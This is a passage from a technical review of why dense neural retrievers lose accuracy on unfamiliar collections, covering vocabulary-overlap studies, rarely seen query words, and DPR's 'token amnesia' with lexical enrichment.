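| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 18.4 | 34.6 | 11.4 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 10.5 | 23.3 |

Ren and colleagues measured overlap as the weighted Jaccard similarity between the 10,000 most frequent words in each source's query set and those in each target's, excluding stop words such as "the". For each target, they ranked the sources by retrieval score and plotted their overlap with the target. Sources with more overlap scored higher, with a few exceptions. Document overlap showed a similar pattern.

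They report no correlation coefficient, and each target has only a handful of sources. Five sources, for example, can be ranked in 120 orders. Five of those orders match the overlap ranking exactly or with one pair of neighbours swapped, so chance alone would produce a match that good about 4 percent of the time. Six targets would make a coincidence much less likely if they were independent tests, but the same few models appear in all six.

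Good sources are mostly good on every target, which overlap does not obviously explain. MS MARCO is the best source on four of the six targets, and HotpotQA is the worst on five. Because overlap depends on both the source and the target, we might expect the best source to vary more. Rankings do change somewhat between targets. SearchQA beats the Wikipedia version of NQ by 14 points on SciFact but loses to it by four on FiQA. Ren and colleagues connect SearchQA's better results to the kind of questions it contains. MS MARCO may have the broadest vocabulary, or it may be a better training set for reasons unrelated to words.

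### Changing the queries and passages separately

Ren and colleagues also tried to change one part of the training data at a time. The scores below are averages over the six targets.

| What changed | Training queries | Training passages | MRR@10 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | NQ | MS MARCO | 29.2 |
| | MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 37.4 |
| Source, with about 50,000 queries each | NQ | Wikipedia | 29.2 |
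| | MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 37.2 |
| Passages | NQ | Wikipedia | 33.1 |
| | NQ | MS MARCO | 29.2 |
| | NQ | Both | 30.7 |
| Number of passages | MS MARCO v2 | 1.4 million | 39.1 |
| | MS MARCO v2 | 14 million | 37.9 |
| | MS MARCO v2 | 138 million | 38.1 |

When both models were trained on MS MARCO passages, the one trained with MS MARCO queries scored 8.2 points higher than the one trained with NQ queries. Part of that difference probably comes from the labels, because Ren and colleagues found relevant MS MARCO passages for the NQ queries by searching for the short answer, which irrelevant passages can also contain. The model trained on NQ queries with their original Wikipedia passages scored 33.1, about four points below the MS MARCO model.

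The number of queries doesn't explain MS MARCO's advantage. Training on a tenth of its queries, about 50,000, gave an average score of 37.2, while training on about the same number from NQ gave 29.2. Using all 500,000 MS MARCO queries raised the average only to 39.6. The amount of data matters more when there is very little of it. The average for NQ rose from 19.4 with 5,000 queries to 28.5 with 25,000.

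This comparison is imperfect because the two sources differ in their passages as well as their queries. NQ with Wikipedia also scored 29.2 in this experiment but 33.1 in another that used nearly the same data. Details of the training setup can apparently move the average by about four points, so smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

The passage experiments give less support to the vocabulary explanation. If familiarity with the target's passages were very important, a model trained with NQ queries and MS MARCO passages should do well on MS MARCO. It scored 20.3, compared with 21.5 for the model trained on Wikipedia passages, though the noisier labels may have hidden some benefit from the familiar passages.

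Making the passage collection a hundred times larger didn't help on the six targets either. This isn't a strong test of vocabulary, though, because the larger collections only supplied different wrong passages for training, while the queries and their relevant passages stayed the same. Ren and colleagues calculated a vocabulary overlap of 93.8 percent between the smallest sample and the full collection, but they again counted only the 10,000 most frequent words. The full collection could contain many more rare words without changing that figure much.

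The paper's appendix has a more telling comparison, in which models trained on the four Wikipedia-based question sets were tested on each other's questions. The models always searched the collection that had supplied their training passages. Nearly every model beat BM25 on the other sets, except when the target was HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, BM25 scored 33.2, while the models trained on SearchQA and NQ scored 24.8 and 25.4. A model trained on HotpotQA's own questions scored 34.9. Unfamiliar passages can't be the main cause of that loss, so it must have more to do with HotpotQA's questions, which average 20 words.

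### Removing similar queries from training

Another approach is to use one collection and control how closely the training queries resemble the test queries. Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, call it interpolation when a test query has at least one similar training query, and extrapolation when it has none.

Ordinary MS MARCO tests contain a lot of interpolation, meaning test queries that resemble training queries. Annotators examined 100 test queries and found a training query with exactly the same intent for 34, and one with a similar intent for another 19. In a related test set, the query "average wedding dress alteration cost" closely matches the training query "average cost for wedding dress alterations". This overlap somewhat raises a model's score on familiar data, which exaggerates how much accuracy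 it loses elsewhere.

Tests on other collections have this problem too. *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (2022) covers three older test sets, including Robust04 from BEIR. Between 69 and 76 percent of their topics had near-duplicates in MS MARCO or ORCAS, another set of search queries.

Zhan and colleagues trained each model twice and tested it on the same 97 queries. One training set consisted of the queries most similar to the test queries, and the other excluded those similar queries. With 45,000 training queries, switching from the first set to the second lowered the dense retriever's nDCG@10 from 0.647 to 0.558 and SPLADE's from 0.615 to 0.512, but ColBERT's only from 0.649 to 0.633. With 200,000 training queries, the dense retriever still lost 11 percent, but SPLADE lost only 5 percent.

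So a dense retriever can lose a good deal of accuracy even when the collection of passages hasn't changed. But this doesn't show that missing words are responsible, because Zhan and colleagues measured similarity with query vectors, which reflect topic and phrasing as well as words. They chose vectors over word matching because annotators judged the queries found with vectors to be more similar.

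They then trained 48 dense retrievers in various ways and compared the retrievers' scores on these tests with their scores on 14 BEIR datasets. On nine of the datasets, BEIR scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.94 with extrapolation scores, compared with 0.54 to 0.79 with interpolation scores. (A rank correlation of 1 means both sets of scores put the retrievers in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) This suggests that retrievers use similar abilities to handle unfamiliar queries within MS MARCO and to handle other collections.

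The other five datasets didn't fit this pattern. For FEVER, Climate-FEVER and Touché, the correlation was negative. Zhan and colleagues suspect that most of the exceptions occur because those datasets define relevance differently, for example as evidence for a claim or, in ArguAna, as a counterargument. A retriever whose training text included every word in ArguAna could still return passages that agree with the query. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (2023) also treats a new definition of relevance as a different kind of shift from a new subject or text length.

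Lupart, Formal and Clinchant (2022), in *MS-Shift*, connected this kind of experiment to word overlap. They grouped MS MARCO queries into five topics, trained each model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. The loss below is relative to the average score of models whose training included the tested topic.

| Topic left out of training | Dense | SPLADE | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and public figures | 8.3% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
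| Dated events | 18.0% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Prices and units | 9.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Medical treatments | 11.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Biology and physics | 8.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Removing dated events from the training set caused the largest loss in all three models, though the dense retriever still beat BM25 on that topic, with an MRR@10 of 0.305 against 0.259. Removing the most technical topics caused smaller losses. The biology and physics topic had one of the highest vocabulary overlaps with the remaining queries, perhaps because closely related medical queries were still in the training set.

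Lupart and colleagues made three more groups based on question words, such as "how" or "who", and plotted the loss for all eight groups against weighted Jaccard similarity. For every neural model tested, losses were generally smaller where the overlap was higher. This is better evidence than a comparison across BEIR because the collection and the task stayed the same.

Leaving groups of questions out of the training set still doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. Removing a topic removes its words, but also examples of what counts as a good answer on that topic. When the groups are defined by question word, the split itself lowers the overlap. Removing all the "how" questions, for example, makes the word "how" much rarer in the training set, so the weighted Jaccard similarity falls even if the remaining words are the same. A low score can then be a sign of an unfamiliar kind of question.

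### Can anyone predict the loss in advance?

With a useful measure of overlap, an engineer should be able to predict whether a retriever will work on a new collection before anyone has labelled test queries. The results so far are mixed.

Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search*, compared 11 dense retrievers all trained on MS MARCO labels. As with ANCE and TAS-B on TREC-COVID, models whose labelled training data had the same vocabulary got very different results on the same target. On SciFact, their nDCG@10 ranged from 0.452 to 0.677, compared with 0.665 for BM25. Vocabulary overlap with the labelled data may help predict which targets are difficult, but it is the same for all 11 models, so we can't use it to choose between them.

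Khramtsova and colleagues ranked the models by how similar their vectors for the source and the target were. They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order and about 0 for a random one. Ranking by similarity between queries gave an average of 0.135, and ranking by similarity between collections gave 0.247. Ranking the models by their MS MARCO scores did better, at 0.524.

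Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, looked for individual documents that a retriever would probably miss. Their method uses each document as a query, randomly blanks out parts of its representation, and treats the nearest other documents as relevant. It then calculates how much the contrastive loss would change the model's parameters. A large change suggests that the model handles the document poorly.

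The BGE retriever's average recall over ten BEIR datasets was 73.5 percent for all documents and 65.0 percent for the documents the method flagged. Most of this difference came from a few datasets, especially DBPedia (59.7 versus 31.5 percent) and Climate-FEVER. The difference was about one point on FiQA, and recall on SciFact was nearly perfect for both groups. DBPedia and Climate-FEVER both use Wikipedia text, so the method seems to detect something other than specialist vocabulary.

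Yüksel and Kamps (2025), in *On Correlating Factors for Domain Adaptation Performance*, studied GPL, a method that generates artificial queries from the target's documents and trains the retriever on them. Across BEIR and LoTTE, accuracy improved more when the generated queries shared more vocabulary with the target documents, and also when they included a greater variety of question types. This supports a role for vocabulary, but it concerns the gain from extra training, not the original drop in accuracy. Queries that share the target's words are also likely to share its topics, so topic may explain part of the gain.

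The choice of measure may matter too. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes tests of whether word frequencies alone can predict which of three training collections will give language models the best accuracy on each of nine tasks. Unigram cross-entropy, −sum of T_k × ln(S_k), ranked the collections correctly on all nine, while two cosine measures of word overlap and two other alternatives did not.

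Cross-entropy keeps rising as a target word becomes rarer in the training text. Weighted Jaccard similarity hardly changes once the word is ten times rarer in the training text than in the target, because the smaller of the two frequencies is then close to zero. Cross-entropy could therefore be better for detecting an effect of rare words, although these tests did not involve retrievers.

Retrieval studies mostly leave pretraining text out of their overlap calculations. Measuring overlap with the labelled examples alone can make a word look less familiar than it is, since the model may know it from pretraining. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) reports that the similarity between pretraining and target text correlates strongly with the improvement in a model's representations.

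### What would separate words from everything else?

Collections that use different words usually differ in other ways too. A biomedical collection has unfamiliar terms, but it also has unfamiliar topics, longer passages than MS MARCO, and questions from specialists instead of the general public. If any of these other differences makes retrieval harder, accuracy will fall along with word overlap even if the unfamiliar words have no effect.

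Ren and colleagues noticed that results on ArguAna, whose queries average 193 words, and Quora, whose documents average only 11, often departed from the general pattern. They could not determine what text length itself contributed.

A retriever can also do badly when the words are ordinary. *Reproduction Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers "tip of the tongue" queries, in which people describe something whose name they have forgotten, with clues such as "one of the actors had curly hair". These queries have a median length of 121 words, compared with six in MS MARCO. The MRR@10 of ConstBERT, a relative of ColBERT, fell from 0.390 on MS MARCO to 0.043 on these queries. Some of this fall must reflect how hard the queries are. In a test with shortened queries, accuracy stopped improving after about 20 words, so most of the extra text did not help the model.

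A direct test of vocabulary would change the words and leave everything else alone. It could replace selected terms in a target collection with invented ones, consistently in the queries and the passages. If "statin" became "velmar" everywhere, BM25 would give every passage the same score as before, because the word counts would be unchanged. The topics, question types and relevance labels would also stay the same, so any accuracy a dense retriever lost would be due to the unfamiliar words.

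Invented words are also missing from pretraining, however, so this would measure more than the effect of the labelled examples. To measure that effect alone, researchers could train one model on MS MARCO after deleting every training pair that contains certain real words. They would train a second after deleting the same number of pairs with similar topics and question types but without those words, then test both models on queries that contain them. If a retriever did badly with invented words but lost little accuracy from the deletions, pretraining would be making up for most of what the labelled examples lack. None of the studies above ran either experiment.

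## Do neural retrievers match important words they rarely saw in training?

Comparing whole collections doesn't separate the effect of vocabulary from the effects of topic and question type. Looking at one query word at a time partly avoids this problem, because it shows whether a retriever finds the passages that contain the most important words. *Match Your Words!* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2021) tested six retrievers this way, and separately tested words that appeared in almost no training queries.

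### How much should a word matter?

Their measure is the Robertson-Sparck Jones weight, which dates from 1976. If p is the share of relevant passages that contain a word, and r is the share of all other passages that contain it, the weight is

ln( [p / (1 − p)] / [r / (1 − r)] )

The weight is high when a word is common in relevant passages and rare elsewhere, about zero when it is equally common in both, and negative when it is rarer in relevant passages than elsewhere.

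Formal and colleagues calculated two weights for each query word. The true weight uses the passages that annotators marked as relevant, while the system weight treats the retriever's top 100 passages as the relevant ones. They subtracted the true weight from the system weight. A negative difference means that too few of the top 100 contain the word, so the retriever undervalues it, while a positive difference means that the retriever overvalues it.

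Suppose 10 of 10,000 passages are relevant to the query "statin muscle pain". Eight of the 10 contain "statin", and so do 40 of the other passages. The true weight of "statin" is ln((8/2) / (40/9,950)), or 6.90. A retriever with 44 of those 48 "statin" passages in its top 100 has a system weight of 7.57, which is 0.67 above the true weight. A retriever with only 24 of them has a system weight of 4.87, which is 2.03 below it.

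One of the real test queries was "does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia". The true weights of its five words, in order, are −1.12, 14.85, 13.12, 4.34 and 8.34, so the name of the bacterium matters far more than "cause". These are the weights for "legionella":

| | Weight | Difference from true weight |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 14.85 | |
| BM25 | 15.08 | +0.23 |
| ColBERT | 13.65 | −1.20 |
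| SPLADE | 13.42 | −1.43 |
| Bi-encoder | 10.63 | −4.22 |

The bi-encoder is a plain dense retriever, trained much like DPR.

A difference of −4.22 is less extreme than it looks, because the weight changes very steeply when nearly all of the top 100 passages contain the word. Suppose all of BM25's top 100 contained "legionella", and we add 0.5 to each count, the usual way to avoid dividing by zero. The bi-encoder's weight would then correspond to roughly 70 of its top 100 containing the word, and the weights of SPLADE and ColBERT to about 98. Thirty passages about the wrong bacterium would still make the results much worse if they ranked near the top, but the measure ignores the order within the top 100.

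A retriever can also weight words accurately and still rank passages badly. BM25 doesn't undervalue words, but TAS-B ranked passages better for the test queries because it can also find relevant passages that use different words from the query.

### Words that few training queries contained

The test used 97 queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks, public evaluations that search the MS MARCO passages. The neural models were also trained on MS MARCO, so the test used a familiar collection. Of the words in the test queries, 499 occurred in at least ten of the more than 500,000 training queries, and 42 occurred in fewer than ten.

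All 42 rarely seen words had true weights above 8, so Formal and colleagues compared them with familiar words that also had weights above 8. Every system except BM25 gave the rarely seen words significantly lower weights, relative to their true weights, than it gave the familiar words. This includes doc2query-T5, which uses a neural model to predict questions each passage could answer, adds them to the passage, and then ranks with BM25.

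They also compared nDCG@10 between 37 queries that contained a rarely seen word and 55 queries that contained a familiar word of similar weight. Nine queries were in both groups.

| System | Change in nDCG@10 with rarely seen words | Change relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.10 | |
| doc2query-T5 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| TAS-B | about 0 | −0.10 |
| SPLADE | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Bi-encoder | −0.27 | −0.37 |
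| ColBERT | −0.38 | −0.48 |

BM25 probably improved because the words rarely seen in training were also rarer in the passages, with an average idf of 10.9 instead of 7.3, and so narrowed the search to fewer passages. The neural models had the same words available but apparently made less use of them, as the vocabulary explanation predicts.

The scores are weaker evidence than the weights, though. The two groups contain different queries, so a few unusually hard ones among the 37 could account for much of a model's loss. BM25 improved on the 37, so they probably weren't harder in general, but their topics or phrasing could still make them harder for neural models.

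The test also doesn't show which kind of training matters. A word that is rare in the training queries is usually rare in pretraining text too, and the tokeniser is more likely to split it into fragments. Either kind of rarity, or the splitting, could make a model undervalue the word.

### Why did ColBERT lose so much and TAS-B so little?

TAS-B and the bi-encoder are both dense retrievers trained on labelled queries from MS MARCO, so the 42 words were equally rare in both models' labelled queries. Yet only the bi-encoder's score fell. TAS-B had the stronger training method. If the result is reliable, a dense retriever can learn to handle rare words fairly well without seeing more labelled examples of them.

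Van Marken and Petcu (2025) found direct evidence that TAS-B keeps track of matching words. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, they added a query word to some passages and a meaningless filler word to copies of the same passages. They then copied internal values from the first version into the second to find which parts of the model raised the score. Most of the effect came from three of the model's 72 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The experiment used the 100 queries whose scores changed most when the word was added, so it shows that TAS-B can count matching words, but not how well it does so for rare ones.

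ColBERT's loss is harder to explain because it compares tokens one by one, which should make it good at matching unusual words. The same three researchers had found evidence of this in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (2020). They measured how much higher ColBERT scored a query word when its best match in the passage was the same word instead of a different one. This bonus for exact matches tended to be larger for rarer words, and its correlation with idf was 0.667. In a query about "left ventricular hypertrophy", the bonus was 0.64 for "left", 1.14 for "ventricular" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy".

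Rare words also had about the same vector in every context, unlike common words, so two occurrences of a rare word such as "hypertrophy" are easy to match. Retrieval training strengthened both effects. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) likewise found that ColBERT gives more weight to exact matches and less to stop words.

However, the 2020 analysis covered only passages that BM25 had already selected, while the later test had ColBERT search the whole collection. The 2020 analysis also calculated idf from the passages. A word can be rare in the passages without being equally rare in the training queries, so the correlation doesn't show what ColBERT does with words it rarely saw in training.

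ColBERT's results on BEIR make a general weakness on unfamiliar words unlikely. It scored slightly higher than BM25 both on average and on BioASQ, whose biomedical questions contain many words that are rare in web searches. If rarely seen words typically lowered its score by 0.38, it should have done much worse.

The two versions of ColBERT may also have differed. Formal and colleagues used publicly released copies of TAS-B, SPLADE and doc2query-T5, but not of ColBERT or the bi-encoder, the two models with the largest losses. The ColBERT figure also comes from only 37 queries, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

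### A larger test on familiar text

*Are We There Yet?* (Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues, 2022) compared TAS-B with BM25 and several improved versions of word matching on about 49,000 MS MARCO queries that were not in the training set. The queries were grouped by the frequency of their rarest word. TAS-B had the highest MRR@10 even when the training data contained practically no examples of that word. This surprised the researchers, two of whom, Mitra and Craswell, had expected in 2017 that vector matching would represent rare terms badly.

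This is much better evidence about TAS-B than 37 queries can provide, and like the smaller test, it suggests that TAS-B performs well. It provides no evidence about the bi-encoder or ColBERT. The passages were also familiar web text, so the result may not carry over to a collection where nearly every query contains specialist terms.

A dense retriever can mistakenly return a passage that shares no words with the query, which BM25 cannot do. In a second test, Hofstätter and colleagues counted how often a dense retriever's first result shared at most one token with the query. Annotators then judged whether those passages were relevant anyway.

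| Model | No shared token | Relevant anyway | One shared token | Relevant anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT without retrieval training | 46.5% | 0% | 30.1% | 0% |
| Trained on MS MARCO labels only | 0.33% | 31.3% | 3.75% | 58.0% |
| TAS-B | 0.08% | 62.2% | 2.64% | 71.5% |

Without retrieval training, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) mostly failed, and none of the 100 results that annotators checked was relevant. So pretraining alone does not teach a model to rank passages by matching words. TAS-B's first result shared no token with the query for only 37 of 49,000 queries, or 0.08 percent (the paper misprints this as 0.01 percent). The result was irrelevant for only 14 of those 37 queries.

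This test catches only extreme failures. A passage about another cause of pneumonia would share "cause" and "pneumonia" with the legionella query, so it would pass without mentioning "legionella", the most important word. The Robertson-Sparck Jones weight would detect that error.

Hofstätter and colleagues also looked for queries on which BM25 ranked the labelled passage first and the dense retriever left it out of its top ten. They found 911 for the model trained on labels alone and 472 for TAS-B. But annotators judged TAS-B's first result relevant for 64 percent of those 472, so its first result was irrelevant for only about 170 of them, or 0.35 percent of all queries.

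### When a word's frequency changes

A model can also learn word weights that suit the frequencies in its training collection but are wrong for another collection. Contrastive training rewards anything that separates the right passage from the negatives. If "statin" is rare in the training passages, few negatives contain it, so training can give a match on it a large effect. Training gives a smaller effect to a common word like "cost", because many negatives contain it too.

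The old weight for "statin" would be too high in the cholesterol collection. In a collection of coronavirus abstracts, "cost" might be rare and very informative, so its old weight would be too low. BM25 would correct both weights by recounting how many documents contain each word in the new collection.

*Contextual Document Embeddings* (2024) describes this lost ability to update word statistics as a disadvantage of neural models, and proposes an encoder that uses information from the target collection. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) locates such a weight in the embedding matrix of one cross-encoder, which holds a trained starting vector for every token. The strongest pattern in that matrix follows idf, and changing a token's value in the pattern made matches on that token count for more or less in the ranking.

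Formal and colleagues tested the effect of a new collection using TREC-COVID (50 queries) and FiQA (648 queries). They separated query words that were about five times as common in the new collection as in MS MARCO from words whose frequency had changed less. The first group had 112 words in TREC-COVID and 428 in FiQA, and neural models undervalued these words.

If outdated frequencies were the main problem, the models should overvalue words that have become more common, like "statin" in the cholesterol collection, but they undervalue them. A more likely explanation is that these words are specialist terms from the target field. Few MS MARCO queries would have contained them, so the models had little chance to learn that they matter. If so, the transfer test shows the same weakness as the test with 42 words, in a much larger sample of words.

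Formal and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the models may have learned a kind of term importance specific to their training data. They did not separately analyze words that are rarer in the target data than in the training data, which models relying on outdated frequencies should undervalue. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar words than that they rely on outdated frequencies, although both may be true.

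These are the average differences between system weight and true weight over all the query words:

| System | MS MARCO | TREC-COVID and FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | −0.26 | −0.38 |
| TAS-B | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| ColBERT | +0.03 | +0.18 |
| SPLADE | +0.03 | +0.30 |

Both dense retrievers undervalued words more on the new collections, while ColBERT and SPLADE overvalued them on average. ColBERT's overvaluing is more consistent with its good results on BEIR than its large loss on the 37 queries is. But an average can hide a mix of overvalued and undervalued words, and the differences varied more from word to word on the new collections. Their standard deviation, compared with BM25's, rose from about 0.8 to about 1.1.

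A retriever can undervalue some words and still outperform BM25. TAS-B beat BM25 by six points on FiQA in the BEIR tests. BM25 overvalued query words by an average of 0.83 on the new collections. Overvaluing can also do harm, because it favours passages that repeat the query over relevant ones that use synonyms.

Iida and Okazaki (2022), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Sparse Retrieval*, applied the same kind of analysis to SPLADE on biomedical and scientific text. They added specialist words to its vocabulary, continued its pretraining on text from the field, and multiplied its passage weights by idf values from the target collection. Together, these changes corrected SPLADE's trouble matching words that were rare in its training data, while training on artificial queries with GPL did not. The result supports the idea that missing vocabulary and unsuitable weights cause the problem,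 but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### What about newer models?

Nobody seems to have repeated the Robertson-Sparck Jones analysis on the embedding models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent study is on code search. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 dense encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on finding the files a programmer edited to make a described change.

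One study compared BM25 with a code-search encoder from Jina on 604 queries, and identified the rarest word each query shared with a relevant file. The encoder led BM25 by 0.217 nDCG@10 in the quarter of queries where that word was most common, but by only 0.050 in the quarter where it was rarest. When BM25 could search whole files instead of short chunks, which suits it better, the encoder's lead of 0.125 became a deficit of 0.046.

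This pattern resembles the one from 2021, but Xue and colleagues measured how rare a word was in the code being searched, not in the encoder's training data. BM25 does better when a shared word is rare, so the encoder's lead can shrink even if the encoder handles the word well. The relationship was also weak for individual queries (a correlation of −0.124). On 29 new repositories it had the same direction, but the uncertainty range included zero.

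Xue and colleagues also replaced the five rarest shared words in each query with made-up strings. On Python code, both the encoder and BM25 lost between a third and almost half of their nDCG@10, so the encoder evidently relied on those words about as much as BM25 did. But most of the replaced words were ordinary, so replacing them may also have removed some of the query's meaning. This test also differs from the experiment with invented words suggested earlier, because the made-up strings no longer matched the files.

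Some evidence suggests that better models rely less on shared words. *What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of searches for Arabic poems, found that the more accurate dense encoders were less affected by changes in word overlap on one of two datasets. The correlation was −0.73 across only nine models, and the other dataset showed no such relationship.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, instead studied the token vectors inside existing retrievers. They trained a small network to describe each vector with 16 features from a list of 32,768, then ran BM25 with the features in place of words. They computed each feature's idf from the collection being searched. For both single-vector models they tested, Contriever and Nomic Embed v1.5, this ranked passages better than the model's usual comparison of vectors. The token vectors must therefore contain useful information that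 the usual score leaves out. Computing idf from the searched collection may account for some of the improvement, but the method also replaces one vector per passage with many separate features, so the result doesn't show how much the idf values helped.

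## How can a passage vector lose a word that is in the passage?

A dense retriever probably loses some of the useful information in its token vectors when it turns them into a single passage vector, and information about a rare word can be weakened or lost at several steps in that process.

### From word to vector

Tokenisation comes first. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, give a real example from DPR, a passage about a duet by the country singers Linda Davis and Reba McEntire. BERT's vocabulary contains "linda" and "davis" as whole words, but the tokeniser cuts the other name into five pieces:

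`re ##ba mc ##ent ##ire`

The ## marks a piece that continues the one before it. Each piece starts with the same vector in every word that contains it, so the starting vectors for "##ent" and "##ire" are not specific to this singer.

Splitting words into pieces makes matching harder even without a neural network. Ram and colleagues ran BM25 on BERT's pieces instead of whole words. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named people, places and things, top-20 accuracy fell from 71.4 to 66.2 percent. On BEIR, nDCG@10 fell only from 0.429 to 0.416. BM25 software often strips word endings too, which may account for some of the difference. DPR's accuracy on EntityQuestions was 49.7 percent, far below BM25's score on pieces. So the pieces still hold enough information to find most of these passages, and DPR fails to use it.

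BERT's layers can then recombine the pieces of a split word, because the vector for "##ba" can encode that "re" comes before it. A rare name appears few times in the pretraining text, though, so BERT had few chances to learn what its pieces mean together. Mixing in information from the surrounding words may also make the name's vector represent something more general, such as "a country singer". But the 2020 analysis of ColBERT found that rare words keep almost the same vector in every context, so mixing alone probably doesn't erase them.

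The passage's representation shrinks most at pooling, where DPR keeps only the special marker's vector. If a model averages the token vectors instead, a one-token word in a 130-token passage contributes less than 1 percent of the average. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, call this reduction a representation bottleneck and argue that it inevitably loses information.

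Training largely determines which information the vector keeps, because the encoder only has to score the correct passage above the negatives in its batch. Suppose the duet passage is the only one in its batch about country music, and its topic alone puts it 10 points above each of the 127 other answer passages. The loss is then ln(1 + 127 × e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.006, and storing the singer's name could hardly lower it. But at search time the passage competes with 21 million others, many of them about country duets, and the name is essential for telling them apart.

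DPR's additional negative, a passage that BM25 ranks highly, may do little to make the encoder store names. It often contains the same name as the correct passage, so storing the name would raise both passages' scores without separating them. ANCE uses negatives that the model itself ranks highly. These are more likely to be about a similar singer with a different name, so training on them should do more to make the encoder distinguish names.

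### Reading a vector as a list of words

Nobody can tell which words a passage vector represents by looking at its 768 numbers. Ram and colleagues found a way to translate them. BERT's pretraining included a word-prediction layer, which turns a token's vector into a probability for every piece in the vocabulary. DPR starts from BERT but doesn't use this layer, so retrieval training leaves it unchanged. They fed DPR's finished vectors into it:

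P(i) = exp(vᵢ · g(e)) / sum over all pieces j of exp(vⱼ · g(e))

Here e is the vector of a query or passage, vᵢ is the starting vector of piece i, and g is a transformation that BERT learned in pretraining. The result ranks all roughly 30,000 pieces by how strongly e points to them.

Most of the lists make sense, even though pretraining had only used the layer on single tokens. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the list includes "justices", the usual term, and "nine", the answer. The list for a passage about the Great Lakes includes "freshwater", "ontario" and "erie". The top 20 for the duet passage include no piece of either singer's name. They are mostly words such as "he", "you", "love" and "does", which come from the song's title, "Does He Love You".

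Ram and colleagues then checked where the words a question shares with its relevant passage appear in the two lists, using Natural Questions and ignoring stop words.

| Shared words found in | BERT before retrieval training | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Question's top 20 | 16% | 63% |
| Passage's top 20 | 8% | 53% |
| Passage's top 100 | | 69% |

Retrieval training therefore makes a dense retriever much more sensitive to word overlap, although the loss doesn't explicitly reward it. But 31 percent of the shared words are still missing from the passage's top 100.

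The passage encoder also gives more weight to some of a passage's words than to others. Words that also occur in the question have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.261, compared with 0.030 for the passage's words in general. The encoder produces the passage vector before any question arrives, so it must have learned to predict which words people will ask about.

This matters a lot for unfamiliar collections because the encoder learned these predictions from the training questions. If few of those questions named a drug or an enzyme, the encoder may give little weight to the words a specialist would search for. That would fit the finding that encoders undervalue rarely seen words, although Ram and colleagues didn't compare specialist words with ordinary ones.

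### Does a forgotten word cause the failure?

Ram and colleagues use "token amnesia" for cases in which a passage contains a word but the passage's vector ranks it low. Their main example is the EntityQuestions query "Where was Michael Jack born?". The relevant passage says that Michael Jack was born in Folkestone, England, and its title contains "michael". But "michael" is not among the words the passage's vector ranks highest, and DPR fails to retrieve the passage.

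To see whether this happens regularly, they selected questions from Natural Questions and EntityQuestions for which BM25 ranked a correct passage in its top five, so matching words was enough to find it. For each passage, they looked up the words it shared with the question and recorded the worst rank among them in the passage's list. The typical worst rank was much better when DPR also ranked the passage in its top five than when DPR missed it. The question vectors showed the same trend.

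This is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. An unusual passage might get a poor vector overall, which would worsen both the word list and the ranking without one causing the other. The word-prediction layer may also miss a word that the vector represents, since no one trained it on DPR's vectors. DPR itself doesn't use these lists and ranks passages by the inner product of two vectors.

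The example also shows that amnesia can affect familiar words, since "Michael" is a very common name that BERT's tokeniser keeps as a single token. A vocabulary gap between the training and target text may make amnesia worse, but a vector can lose a word even without such a gap.

### Putting the words back

If missing words cause the failures, adding them to the vectors should help. Ram and colleagues do this with lexical enrichment, which leaves the encoder unchanged. For every piece t in the vocabulary, they search for a vector s(t) that makes the word-prediction layer output t almost exclusively. They stop when the loss reaches 0.1, at which point t has a probability of about 90 percent. They then whiten these vectors, which makes their dimensions uncorrelated and equal in variance.

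To enrich a text with n pieces x₁ to xₙ, they average the vectors of its pieces, weighted by idf, and add the result to the original vector e:

ℓ = (1/n) × sum of idf(xᵢ) × s(xᵢ)

e′ = e + λ × ℓ / |ℓ|

Dividing by |ℓ| gives every added vector the same length, and λ sets its strength. The method treats queries and passages in the same way and ranks with the enriched vectors, which have the same number of dimensions as the originals.

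| Retriever | BEIR, nDCG@10 | With enrichment | EntityQuestions, top-20 accuracy | With enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.214 | 0.264 | 49.7% | 65.4% |
| Spider | 0.274 | 0.295 | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| S-MPNet | 0.431 | 0.441 | 57.6% | 68.5% |
| BM25 | 0.429 | | 71.4% | |

Enrichment closes 72 percent of DPR's gap to BM25 on EntityQuestions, where almost everything depends on matching a name, but only 23 percent on BEIR, which has a wider mix of tasks. S-MPNet, the strongest of the three dense retrievers, gains 11 points on EntityQuestions but just one on BEIR. Missing words are evidently a big problem for questions about names. Enrichment raises DPR's top-20 accuracy only from 78.1 to 79.4 percent on Natural Questions, which DPR was trained on.

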